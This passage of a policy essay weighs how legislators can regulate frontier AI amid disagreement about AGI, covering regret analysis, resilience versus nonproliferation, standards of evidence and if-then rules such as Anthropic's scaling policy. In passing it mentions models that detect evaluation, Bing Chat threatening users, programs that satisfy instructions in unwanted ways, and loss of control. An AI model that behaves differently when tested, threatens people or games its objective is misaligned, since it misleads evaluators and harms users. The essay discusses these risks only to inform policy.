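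Licensing is better than nothing only if p is above 25%, and promoting open models only if p is below about 17%. Incident reporting is better than nothing at any p, but it has the highest expected value of the three only when p is between about 9% and 55%. Someone who puts p at 5% should promote open models, and someone who puts it at 70% should choose licensing. So a legislator needs no belief about AGI to prefer incident reporting to nothing, but does need a rough one to prefer it to the other two measures. Real legislatures can often avoid this choice by adopting several measures at once, though strict licensing of developers would make it hard to promote open models as well.

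A legislator can use the last column to choose without estimating p. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same circumstances. Incident reporting falls 10 short of licensing, the best option if AGI comes soon, and 6 short of open models, the best option if it doesn't. Its largest regret is therefore 10, compared with 18 for licensing and 70 for open models, so a legislator who wanted to avoid a bad mistake would choose incident reporting.

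People use "low-regret" more loosely, for a policy that is worth having, or loses little, whether or not AGI comes soon. A policy can lose little without being worth having in both cases. For example, a measure that gains 50 if AGI comes soon and loses 1 otherwise is worth having only if the chance of AGI coming soon is above about 2%, so someone who is certain that AGI is a fantasy should still oppose it.

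### What happens when the stakes are enormous

Someone who believes that licensing would avert a catastrophe might put its payoff if AGI comes soon at 990 instead of 30. Its expected net benefit then becomes 1,000p − 10, where p is the probability that AGI comes soon. Licensing now beats incident reporting once p exceeds about 1.2%, and it overtakes open models to become the best of the three at about 1.7%.

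Minimising regret doesn't help here. Licensing's largest regret is still 18, but incident reporting's rises to 970, so the cautious legislator now has to choose licensing regardless of how likely AGI is.

The argument again depends on a premise about AGI, although nobody has claimed that AGI is near. An advocate can put the chance at only 2% and still conclude that strict licensing is justified. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the 990, and nobody could defend that figure without saying a good deal about what AGI would do.

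The case for "radical optionality", the strategy of keeping governments' options open, uses this kind of reasoning. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing to regulate. They argue that even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the cost a thousand times over. That would require a benefit 20,000 times the cost, or $2 trillion for a $100 million programme. A benefit that large is conceivable if the programme changes the course of a new industrial revolution, but much less plausible if "some positive impact" means that a few officials are slightly better informed.

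Winter and Bullock argue against defending licensing this way. They say that the possible benefits of transformative AI may be as vast as the risks, and that authoritarian countries would probably continue the research anyway. The figure of 990 is open to this objection because it assumes that licensing would certainly help if AGI came soon. Suppose licensing instead had a 52% chance of gaining 990 and a 48% chance of losing 990, perhaps because it gave the lead to a less careful developer. Its expected value if AGI came soon would then be only about 40, and it would beat incident reporting only if p exceeded about 38%. Enormous stakes therefore matter much less to someone who is unsure whether a measure would help or hurt.

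### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject this kind of calculation altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all of them fail for human extinction caused by AI. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do for car crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing an extinction. The second is to use a physical model, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

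In a forecasting tournament from late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the estimates of the least worried quarter of superforecasters.

A good track record wouldn't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%. Detecting this fault with one standard scoring rule would take around a hundred million forecasts. Someone could therefore enormously exaggerate the probability of rare disasters without anyone being able to prove it.

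They also have a political objection. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number that nobody can explain doesn't provide one. They compare the use of such numbers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

The objection applies more to the payoffs in the test than to p. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, although they doubt that AGI is defined well enough to be one. But the figure of 990 incorporates other probabilities, including the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe and the chance that licensing would prevent it. They consider such probabilities baseless, and the example shows how much can depend on them.

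A reader's comment on the essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader agrees that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but asks whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable default, but a rule about who has to give reasons is not evidence about AI.

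A legislature that refuses to estimate p still has to choose. With the payoffs in the table, if it rejects licensing in favour of doing nothing, it is acting as if p were below 25%. It needs to know only whether p is above or below 25%, which is easier than making a precise forecast but may still be too hard. Legg's 65% and Erdil's 20%, for instance, fall on opposite sides of that threshold, though the two forecasts concern different events.

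Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to reject strict rules that rest on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Their argument is weaker against rough ranges for p, which can show which measures are sensitive to it. They reach a similar conclusion by a different argument when they recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

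They develop this idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Like their essay on AGI, the paper is based on the expectation that AI will bring change slowly, as electricity did. It adds that people will remain in control. The fourth and last part is about what policymakers should do when experts disagree about this and probably will continue to.

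Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between policies against superintelligence and policies against human misuse of AI is unlikely to work. They argue that defending against a superintelligence would require concentrating power over AI among a few actors that governments could monitor. They are more worried about people using AI for their own ends, from terrorism to exploitative business, and defending against that means preventing concentration, often by making powerful AI more widely available. A policy halfway between the two might do neither job well.

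Limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI is called nonproliferation. Export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models are all examples. Resilience means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures that promote resilience into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy in general, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
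- Building the knowledge and institutions that good policy needs, through research funding, transparency requirements, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- Direct precautions that help whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.
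- Promoting competition, open models, wide access to AI for defence and a variety of regulators instead of a single one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret". Measures in the last group would help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these too, but cautiously, while being ready to change course.

"No regret" is a slight exaggeration, because transparency rules cost companies money, and money spent on early warning systems can't go to hospitals. But these measures still seem beneficial on balance at both ends of the range. For example, software companies that use AI to find flaws in their own products benefit whether the next attacker is an amateur or a superintelligence.

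The last group is a bet on p, like promoting open models in the table. Being ready to change course only partly protects against losing the bet, because an open release is permanent. Keeping a model closed is easier to reverse, since the developer can release it later. But nonproliferation could also close off options, because a few companies that grew rich under a licensing system might be hard to dislodge.

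Narayanan and Kapoor make several practical arguments against nonproliferation. Many organisations already publish their methods for building capable models, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. As training gets cheaper, enforcement has to become more intrusive to have the same effect. If everyone relies on a few models, a single flaw can expose all their users, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A strategy that depends on keeping models secret can fail all at once if someone steals the weights. Only researchers at the few permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

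They also argue that nonproliferation could increase the risk of superintelligence itself. Developers who trusted their own systems more than they trusted their users might give those systems more autonomy and more access to data so that they could make safety decisions. If that is right, licensing has a negative payoff in both columns of the table, and no value of p would justify it. This argument is more speculative than the others, because a licensing law could forbid that kind of autonomy. But it means that people could agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about licensing.

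In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions can keep a dangerous capability from spreading for a few months at most, because open-weight models are not far behind and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a hard-to-obtain material that every nuclear weapon needs. They conclude that governments should concentrate on preparing for when the capability is widespread.

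AI chips, however, play a role in training new models similar to that of enriched uranium in making nuclear weapons. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 list from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls them America's "asymmetric advantage". Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in it that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. American companies have only about ten times as much available as Chinese companies, partly because China can buy, smuggle or rent the chips. Fist and colleagues think that tighter controls and better protection against copying could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. Even so, a shortage of chips mainly slows the training of frontier models, and does much less to stop someone from using one that is already public.

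A delay of a few months may also be more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast suggests. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to repair vulnerable software. Restriction and resilience work together here, because defenders can do little without the delay and it helps only if they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this in the May essay, where they describe voluntary evaluations before release as a relatively mild measure that could give defenders more time. Compromise therefore seems possible on when a capability spreads, but it is much harder on whether developers may publish the weights of their most capable models, because there is no middle option between publishing weights and withholding them.

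### Lists meant to survive disagreement

If a measure doesn't depend on p, people with very different values of p should be able to support it. A joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, comes close to testing this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence that had come out in the same month as their own *AI as Normal Technology*.

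The *AI 2027* team disagreed sharply with Narayanan and Kapoor about the future of AI. Its three members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which would do almost everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The team also expected AI to improve very rapidly once it fully automated AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected the need for real-world data and experience to hold it back.

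Yet both groups wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believed their systems were safe. They wanted independent auditors to evaluate models during training as well as at the end. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They agreed that governments need more technical expertise, and that information about AI trends and safety incidents should reach the public quickly because rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this openness without expecting an intelligence explosion, because it also helps with more ordinary problems.

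Their agreement went beyond gathering information. Both groups thought that nobody should let current AI systems autonomously run critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. The *AI 2027* team added that people might reasonably hand over some responsibilities after rigorous proof that the AI was safe. The essay doesn't specify what law, if any, should enforce the restriction, which would be harder to agree on.

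The two groups also predicted that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks doubtful, since Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that AI regularly made impressive breakthroughs in mathematics. Mathematics may not be exactly what the two groups meant by science, but they evidently expected slower progress. Their policy recommendations still hold, because disclosure and auditing are no less useful when AI improves faster than expected.

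The essay is good evidence that these measures don't depend on p. It is weaker evidence that their payoffs are positive, because everyone who wrote it already thought AI was dangerous enough to warrant new rules.

The Institute for Progress's list is a harder case because not every item passes the same test. AI company employees had asked governments to "pace" frontier development. In reply, Fist and colleagues, who are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, looked for preparations that make sense in the meantime. They wanted each one to apply only to activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or clearly beneficial even if automated AI research proves harmless. They also wanted to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

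Some of the recommendations easily meet these criteria. Rewriting insecure software, adding genetic sequencing to existing disease surveillance for $80 million a year, and keeping reserves of respirators would all pay off even without AGI. Others cost little, but their value depends more on p. For example, Fist and colleagues want the government and industry to develop ways for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are used without revealing secrets. They say barely 50 people in the world work on this. Like the measure that gains 50 or loses 1, this work could be invaluable if the United States and China ever agreed to limit dangerous AI research, but most of the money would be wasted if they never had reason to.

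The chip controls are the most doubtful items on the list. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed export controls as an example of nonproliferation, but in 2026 they called them "modest" and said that reasonable people could disagree about them. Fist and colleagues count tighter controls as low-regret because a longer American lead would give the country more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. That case depends less on beliefs about AGI than on beliefs about China, and about whether Chinese developers would respond by becoming more efficient. Making it easier to build data centres and power plants, by contrast, is probably worthwhile if AI is an ordinary technology, but someone who wanted to pause AI development would expect to regret it.

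Radical optionality is more explicit about its premises. Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that a technology so important to national security will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that oversight takes years. Someone could reject the first assumption and still accept the last two based on what models can already do to computer networks.

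Their measures are mostly mild. They want developers to report to the government and publish some information. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies, and much better pay and hiring for technical staff in government. They don't want Congress to override state AI laws before deciding what should replace them. Bullock (2026) argues that someone who wants strict regulation should prefer this programme to the status quo, even though it doesn't go far enough.

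Libertarians have more reason to object. Winter and Bullock admit that a government with new tools might find reasons to use them, and they leave broader emergency powers out of their programme because officials could abuse those powers. But they acknowledge that most of the programme would be redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI were clearly not coming. So the measures are low-regret, but only someone who thinks transformative AI is reasonably likely, or the stakes immense, would accept the "radical" part of the proposal, which is to spend almost without limit on them.

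### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

The joint essay achieved what constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a practical decision while leaving their deeper disagreements unresolved. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers who studied present harms and those who studied distant ones seemed to be drifting apart. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, since countries could agree on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

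Stix and Maas also argue that a divided field has less influence. They contrast the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set common standards for genetic engineering with the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public quarrels they describe as a missed opportunity. The comparison is suggestive, but a few cases can't show that unity gave the biologists their influence.

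Their examples from AI include military uses, disinformation and norms for publishing research that people could misuse. Two groups could vote for the same law limiting manipulative technology, one because companies already use it for profit and the other because a future government might use it to make its values permanent.

In a newer example, two groups that disagree about AI's effect on bioterrorism both recommend that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor think bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk, and that existing defences will work against it. Fist and colleagues think AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack knowledge while defenders need factories and equipment. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI "deeply wrong" but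 says their policy conclusions may be correct, because it is even more important not to slow down defence if AI is abnormal.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also stop a conversation that might have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is agreement on something like "responsible AI development", which suppresses the argument without producing a rule. They recommend staying close to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with particular safety tests. They also admit that calling AI policy urgent is itself a judgment that some people would dispute.

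The joint essay shows where such an agreement might break down. Both sides could support an audit but disagree about what to do with the result. Suppose an auditor found a model capable of doing most of a company's AI research. The *AI 2027* team might see the start of an intelligence explosion and want the company to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor might expect the remaining work to become the new bottleneck and recommend more monitoring.

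### What all the lists share and what they leave open

The four recent programmes, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the joint essay, the 23 recommendations and radical optionality, share a substantial core: transparency about safety, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Independent testing or auditing is prominent in the last three, and *AI as Normal Technology* supports outside scrutiny through legal protection for researchers. People who disagree about AGI can support these measures because they mostly produce information or the ability to use it, and better information is useful whether people expect it to confirm their fears or dispel them.

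Agreement hasn't been enough to get the measures adopted nationally. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in May 2026 that they had not seen concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for safety researchers. They blame the federal government's difficulty with ordinary policymaking, since resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. State transparency laws have partly filled the gap, but California can't organise the defence of hospitals and power grids across the country.

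The common core also leaves the most divisive questions open. One is whether developers may publish the weights of their most capable models, since publication helps in one future and could do great harm in the other. Another is whether developers should need a licence. People disagree about both p and whether licensing would make AI safer. A third is how much to spend on preparation. A government that thinks AGI very unlikely might reasonably fund a small testing institute, while one that expects it within three years might want something closer to a wartime programme.

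Officials would also have to decide when to use the powers they had built. Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the federal testing body, to set thresholds in advance for unacceptable risk from automated AI research, such as an AI inventing a practical way to break widely used encryption. If one were crossed, the government would consider moving researchers and computing power from that research to safety and resilience. Setting the thresholds early should make officials less tempted to improvise in a crisis. But a threshold for the speed of self-improvement would be harder to set than one for encryption, for the same reason that the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth are hard to set.

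## How much evidence is needed before regulating

Officials who hold a power in reserve need to know what evidence would justify using it, and legislators face much the same question before creating it. People who leave AGI out of the argument usually answer that the law should respond to what anyone can observe, but this leaves open which observations are enough. An epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help would count, but so might a model's score on a virology exam or a chart showing three years of rising scores.

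### Four standards of evidence

A legislature with a strict standard of evidence would act only on harm that has already occurred. A less strict one would act once tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, or once measurements showed a trend towards that ability. The least strict would act on expert forecasts alone. The dates in the table are approximate, and people could reasonably dispute most of them.

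| Standard | What it would have allowed | From about |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Rules on AI scams, fake sexual images and privacy | Early 2025 |
| | Rules on containing AI agents during tests | Summer 2026 |
| Ability shown in tests | Binding rules for models that are very good at hacking | First half of 2026 |
| Measured trend | Precautions against hacking and biological misuse | 2025 |
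| Expert forecast | General duties to prevent catastrophe, as in SB 1047 | 2023 or 2024 |

Requiring evidence of harm before regulating would have allowed a good deal of AI regulation, but very little of it about frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found established evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, biased or unreliable output, and privacy violations. The evidence on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still unclear. Since then, hacking by AI agents has caused recorded harm in the incidents of 2026. Nobody has recorded a biological attack that depended on AI, so a legislature that required evidence of harm still could not regulate that risk. Few people would accept that, because the first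 such attack might kill a great many people.

Legislators can act earlier if they rely on tests, but their conclusion depends on which test they use. According to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. In the spring of 2025, a legislator could have taken that as proof of a dangerous ability. Yet in a laboratory trial Hong and colleagues ran that summer, access to AI made little difference to how many novices finished the work.

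Tests may also become less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models can also often detect when they are being evaluated, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues warn that this could lead evaluators to underestimate the harm a model would do in use. A legislature that requires test results before it regulates may therefore wait longest for evidence about the most capable models.

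A trend gives more warning. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to reach that point soon. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for hacking, meaning that a version released within months might seriously help with major cyberattacks.

Legislators can use a trend to work out when to start writing a law. In December 2025, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks AI models could do was doubling every eight months. At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in three doublings, or two years. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law, and wants it in force before models can do eight-hour tasks, has to start when models can do one-hour tasks. But trends change, as this one did in 2026. If the doubling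 time fell to four months, the same progress would take one year and the law would come a year late.

Regulating on the basis of forecasts lets governments act earliest, but it also allows the most mistakes. The EU adopted its rules on systemic risk in 2024, when the case for them rested largely on forecasts. California passed SB 53 a year later, when supporters could also cite observed trends.

The order from strict to loose reflects how close the evidence is to actual harm, not how reliable it is. A trend based on hundreds of measurements can be better evidence than one alarming test.

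### The veto of SB 1047 and the call for more evidence

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 based largely on forecasts, and the bill's opponents wanted a stricter standard of evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California told Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

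If evidence means recorded harm, they were right. But the bill's supporters had claimed only that a later model might kill large numbers of people, not that one already had. The letter therefore did not show that the forecasts were wrong, and its objection depended on the assumption that a law should need something better than a forecast.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made a more careful version of the argument the same year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, which presumably means policy that is costly or hard to reverse. They asked researchers and policymakers to classify the ways AI could cause harm, study the marginal risk of each, classify possible policies, and write a blueprint matching policies to circumstances.

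Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that nobody could tell when these goals had been met. For instance, an existing database already classifies hundreds of AI risks, and they ask what would count as a better one. A government could therefore keep asking for more research indefinitely.

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that the available evidence is biased towards some risks and away from others, partly because AI companies control much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Companies also have a legal reason not to put concerns in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help someone sue the company.

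Other evidence is missing because it is hard to collect. Researchers can easily check whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler bias in its word choice is harder to find and often remains after developers have trained away the open kind. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before breaking apart during its 1986 launch, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

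If companies hold most of the evidence of danger, a government that waits for strong evidence before requiring them to disclose anything may wait forever. Casper and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by treating two kinds of rules differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt disclosure rules sooner.

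The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. They also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not say what regulators should do about any of these. The remaining disagreement is partly about motives. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They also point out that Bommasani's article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect.

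Readers should know about those ties, but the tobacco comparison is weaker than it seems. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, while in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. Someone who sincerely wanted better evidence would use much the same words as someone who wanted delay, so a better way to tell them apart is to ask whether they support rules that would produce the evidence.

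### Which governments were collecting evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that governments could adopt without assuming that any particular risk is real. Governments could set up an AI institute, register frontier models, and require assessments by developers and by outsiders. They could also make developers report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and document their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures.

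They then checked which of the 15 proposals were in place in seven jurisdictions in February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five. China and South Korea had fully adopted three each, and partly adopted several more. Britain, Canada and the United States each had one, an AI institute. Brazil was considering six, at least in part, and had none in force. None of the seven had adopted the proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

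The governments of Britain and the United States, where much of the leading research is done, had done little to collect the evidence that opponents of SB 1047 wanted. This is a fair criticism of anyone who called for evidence and then opposed disclosure. But the comparison is rough because it counts a small registration form and a full outside audit as one measure each. It is also old, and American states have since adopted several of the measures.

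Casper and colleagues describe the burden of registering a model as practically negligible, since the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration but less so for the whole list. An outside audit takes staff time and gives strangers access to valuable secrets, and comparing documents in court could make a company liable for damages. Casper and colleagues answer the slippery-slope worry by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. This seems right, although officials can misread information.

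Legislators also need evidence that a rule works, which gets much less attention than evidence of danger. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives the example of bills in Utah and Washington that would make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether this helps, and users may learn to ignore the notices, including important ones. Frazier wants regulators to intervene only for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier", and wants laws to provide for data collection and to include sunset clauses, so that they expire unless the legislature renews them. But sunset clauses arguably weaken the case for requiring proven risks, because a legislature can act on weaker evidence if a mistake lasts only a few years.

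### Prediction as evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of academics how California should govern frontier AI. Their final report, published in June 2025, explained how the state could act without waiting for harm, and its recommendations informed SB 53. Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, also helped write the best-known call for a high evidentiary standard.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count prediction as evidence alongside observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive damage. They recommend historical comparison, modelling, simulation, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Oil companies' internal documents described the risks of climate change, which shows that prediction can work and that outsiders need access to the predictions.

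Predicting harm from AI is harder than the nuclear example suggests. Physicists could predict the explosion because they had a well-tested theory of what happens inside the bomb. Nobody has a theory like that for what a model will do after another year of training, let alone for how criminals will use it. The example shows that waiting for the harm itself can be absurd, but not how much confidence to place in a forecast about AI.

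Bommasani, Singer and colleagues are more cautious about particular rules and don't endorse any bill. They describe the evidence on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control as inconclusive, and conclude that the state should adopt policies that generate more evidence, such as transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues had made similar proposals four months earlier.

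In the nine months after the veto, developers' own reports of dangerous abilities became more alarming. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By that summer, a legislator who had sincerely asked for more evidence in September 2024 had some reason to reconsider.

### Acting on a risk that nobody can measure

The law professor Matthew Tokson defended SB 1047 shortly before the veto without claiming that the evidence was strong. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject policy based on estimates of extinction risk. They hold that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He writes that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments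 act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, though he accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

He also thinks people can estimate the risk of extinction by breaking it into parts that have precedents. A forecaster can estimate the chance that AI will surpass people in general by looking at the fields where it already has. To estimate the chance that such an AI would have the wrong goals, the forecaster can look at the many programs that satisfied their instructions in an unwanted way, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it all. To estimate the chance that people would then die out, the forecaster can look at the species that humans and invasive animals have displaced. The forecaster then multiplies the three probabilities.

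The three probabilities that Tokson multiplies are hard to estimate. Someone who puts them at 50%, 40% and 50% gets a 10% risk of extinction, while someone who puts them at 20%, 20% and 10% gets 0.4%, and both could cite the same precedents. Tokson's method usefully clarifies where two people disagree, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to change their estimates. He also relies on a survey in which, as he describes it, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put it at 3%.

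Tokson's main argument is for a "maximin" strategy when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. Maximin means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose that if AI is dangerous, the loss will be 100 without regulation and 70 with it. If AI is safe, the loss will be 10 with regulation and zero without it. The worst outcome is a loss of 70 with regulation and 100 without, so maximin favours regulation.

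The strategy would still favour regulation if the cost in the safe case were 60 instead of 10, and if the chance that AI is dangerous were one in a million. Few people would agree with that, which is presumably why Tokson limits the strategy to risks that are "nontrivial" or "meaningful". But deciding whether a risk is trivial requires at least a rough probability, so the strategy doesn't entirely avoid the problem it was meant to solve. The worst case may also be hard to identify. If strict rules gave the lead to a more reckless developer, the worst outcome with regulation could be worse than the worst outcome without it.

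Tokson is still right that uncertainty alone doesn't justify doing nothing. His reasoning supports a modest law well but a drastic one much less, and the worst outcome a drastic law could itself cause also needs examining.

### If-then rules

People who disagree about a forecast may still agree on what to do if it comes true. An if-then rule sets a duty in advance that applies only after a specified finding. For example, a law might require no special precautions today but make a developer guard its model against theft once tests show that the model can help novices build biological weapons. A sceptic who thinks no model will ever be able to do this loses little by agreeing to the rule.

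The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a typical voluntary example. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to add stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, and check that the model didn't need even more protection. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use weapons of mass destruction.

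A conditional rule can apply only when tests prove that a model has a dangerous ability, which puts the burden of proof on whoever is worried, or it can apply unless tests rule the ability out, which puts the burden on the developer. Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Opus 4, so its safeguards took effect without a finding that the model had the dangerous ability. This may be sensible when safeguards are cheap, but banning every model that nobody could prove safe would come close to banning frontier AI.

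A company can also rewrite its own rule as it nears the threshold. Anthropic lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, the last of which changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause and turned some safeguards into industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

 

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an initial worry that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks by dropping its commitment to pause, though Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. A statute would be harder to weaken under commercial pressure, but also harder to correct if its threshold turned out to measure the wrong thing.

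### Amodei's move to binding rules

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed his mind in 2026 about what regulation the evidence could support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he explained why the company had until then mostly asked for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, it seemed clear to him that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons, but he didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He thought laws written that early would probably have missed the main risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason.

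By June he thought that "the risks are clearly here". He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could block a model that failed, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aeroplane.

But his evidence was mainly about hacking. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks and infrastructure. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come not long after. By his own account, only one of the four risks was clearly present, and the case for the others still rested on trends and forecasts. The attack on Hugging Face a month later strengthened the case for loss of control, at least in the broad sense of the term.

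This doesn't make the proposal unreasonable, because it is worth preparing early to test for an ability that may appear within a year. But the power to block a release is substantive regulation, and the evidence for using it was much better for hacking than for the other abilities. Amodei does apply his own standard to stricter measures. He thinks AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but would wait for evidence of that before regulating it that way.

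### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

One of Anthropic's if-then rules concerns how fast AI is improving. It applies if Anthropic observes or expects roughly two years of progress in one year, with AI doing much of the work that causes the speed-up.

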